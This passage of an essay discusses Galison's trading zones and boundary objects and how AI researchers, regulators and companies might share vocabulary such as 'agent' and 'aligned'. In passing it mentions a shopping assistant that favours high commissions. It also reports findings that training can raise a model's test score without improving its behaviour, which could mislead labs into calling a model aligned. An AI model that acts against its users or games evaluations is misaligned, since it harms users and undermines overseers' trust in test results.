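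The historian Peter Galison found similar cooperation in physics. In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its interaction with its own electromagnetic field, and Albert Einstein's theory didn't rely on that idea. As Galison, in *Trading Zone*, explains, they nevertheless agreed that experiments on fast-moving electrons could help decide between their theories. When early results contradicted his, Lorentz conceded that he was "at the end of my Latin". (Einstein doubted that the experimenters had done the work properly, but not that it was relevant.)

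Galison calls this kind of limited common ground a "trading zone", by analogy with peoples who can agree to exchange objects that mean different things to each side. Sometimes the groups develop a simplified language to work together. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers building radar at MIT learned to describe a complicated microwave component as an "equivalent circuit", a simpler circuit with the same effect on the rest of the system. *Trading Zones Revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) argues that such languages are only one of many ways that groups work together.

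### When agreement is only apparent

A later example from Galison helps show when tolerance works. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists (physicists who model particles as tiny strings) were both trying to count the curves of a certain type in a geometric space. Neither group understood much of the other's methods or vocabulary. Galison, in *Trading with the Enemy*, gives their answers:

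| | Number of curves |
|---|---|
| Physicists | 317,206,375 |
| Mathematicians, at first | 2,682,549,425 |
| Mathematicians, after finding an error in their computer program | 317,206,375 |

The two groups later wrote papers together and developed a shared vocabulary. They could start without one because they were counting the same thing, so a mistake by either group would show up as a difference between their counts.

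Economists who discussed Gode and Sunder's random traders had no such check. They could keep agreeing that a "budget constraint" made the market efficient, and nothing would show them that the constraint in the experiment was really a ban on losses.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues, writing about a similar problem in AI governance, call a word a "counterfeit boundary object" when groups understand it in incompatible ways but each assumes the others share its understanding. In a trading zone, by contrast, each group has developed its own local meaning. The distinction is useful, but it depends on what people believe about one another, so one can't tell which kind a word is from its definitions alone. Asking each group to apply the word to the same case would reveal more. For example, two teams might discover before signing a contract that they disagree about whether a shopping assistant that favors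 high commissions is aligned.

Some recent work on AI relies on this kind of common ground. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) is about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It treats the system and the regulation as boundary objects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, discuss the divide between AI safety researchers, who mostly try to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities, and AI ethics researchers, who have concentrated on injustice and tangible harms. They suggest that the two groups cooperate on "bridging problems" that matter to both. Both proposals are promising, but the museum's history suggests that the participants will also need something like Grinnell's notebooks, such as a standard way to report an AI system's failures.

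Shared tests could partly serve the same purpose for alignment. Two laboratories that disagree about whether a model "wants" reward can still check whether they get the same results when they change its beliefs about the grader. But a test score is a weaker check than a count of curves, which has one right answer. Kutasov and colleagues found that training can improve a model's score on a test without improving its behavior elsewhere, so two laboratories could agree on a score and both wrongly conclude that the model was aligned.

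### Who would have to change, and who could make them

The approaches ask different people to change:

| Approach | Who would have to change | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bent's minimum requirements | Many reinforcement learning researchers and modelers, and some companies | Journals and conferences, for their own papers |
| Botti's older terms | People who write about "agentic" or "multiagentic" AI | The same journals and conferences |
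| Saying what the system does | Anyone whose claim depends on the disputed word | Reviewers, lawmakers and the parties to a contract |
| Tolerance with shared procedures | People who work across fields | The partners in each project |

Past attempts to define "agent" for everyone have achieved little. Bent describes formal definitions that Goodwin developed in 1993, in which an agent is "successful" to the extent that it accomplishes its task, "capable" if it has the means to do so, and "perceptive" if it can distinguish the features of the world that matter for the task. In 1999, Weiss still reported in a popular textbook that there was no universally accepted definition. Some authors had also made honesty, benevolence or the ability to move between computers part of the definition. The OECD's recent comparison found features that many definitions share, but no one is obliged to use them.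 Sutton's common model shows another drawback of seeking agreement, since it had to leave out whatever the disciplines don't share.

FIPA's message standards had a more limited aim. Developers could follow them without agreeing on whether their programs had goals, and could test whether a program complied. But the standards didn't last as a common language. Botti sees Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which is meant to standardize how AI assistants connect to other systems, as progress.

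Definitions have worked better where someone has authority over a particular text. The definition of "electronic agent" in the US model law on electronic transactions applies in states that have adopted the law, and it doesn't require economists or AI researchers to change how they use the word "agent". A journal could similarly require authors to define "agent" in each paper without choosing the definition for them.

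Outside such texts, the most powerful group may have the most influence over what a word means. Galison suggests that at the wartime radar laboratory, the physicists had more prestige and supplied the terms, while the engineers supplied many of the methods of calculation. He warns that this pattern may not be universal. If it holds for AI, the companies that sell LLM agents will probably determine what most people mean by "agent", whatever researchers recommend. Researchers may have more influence over how people test these products.
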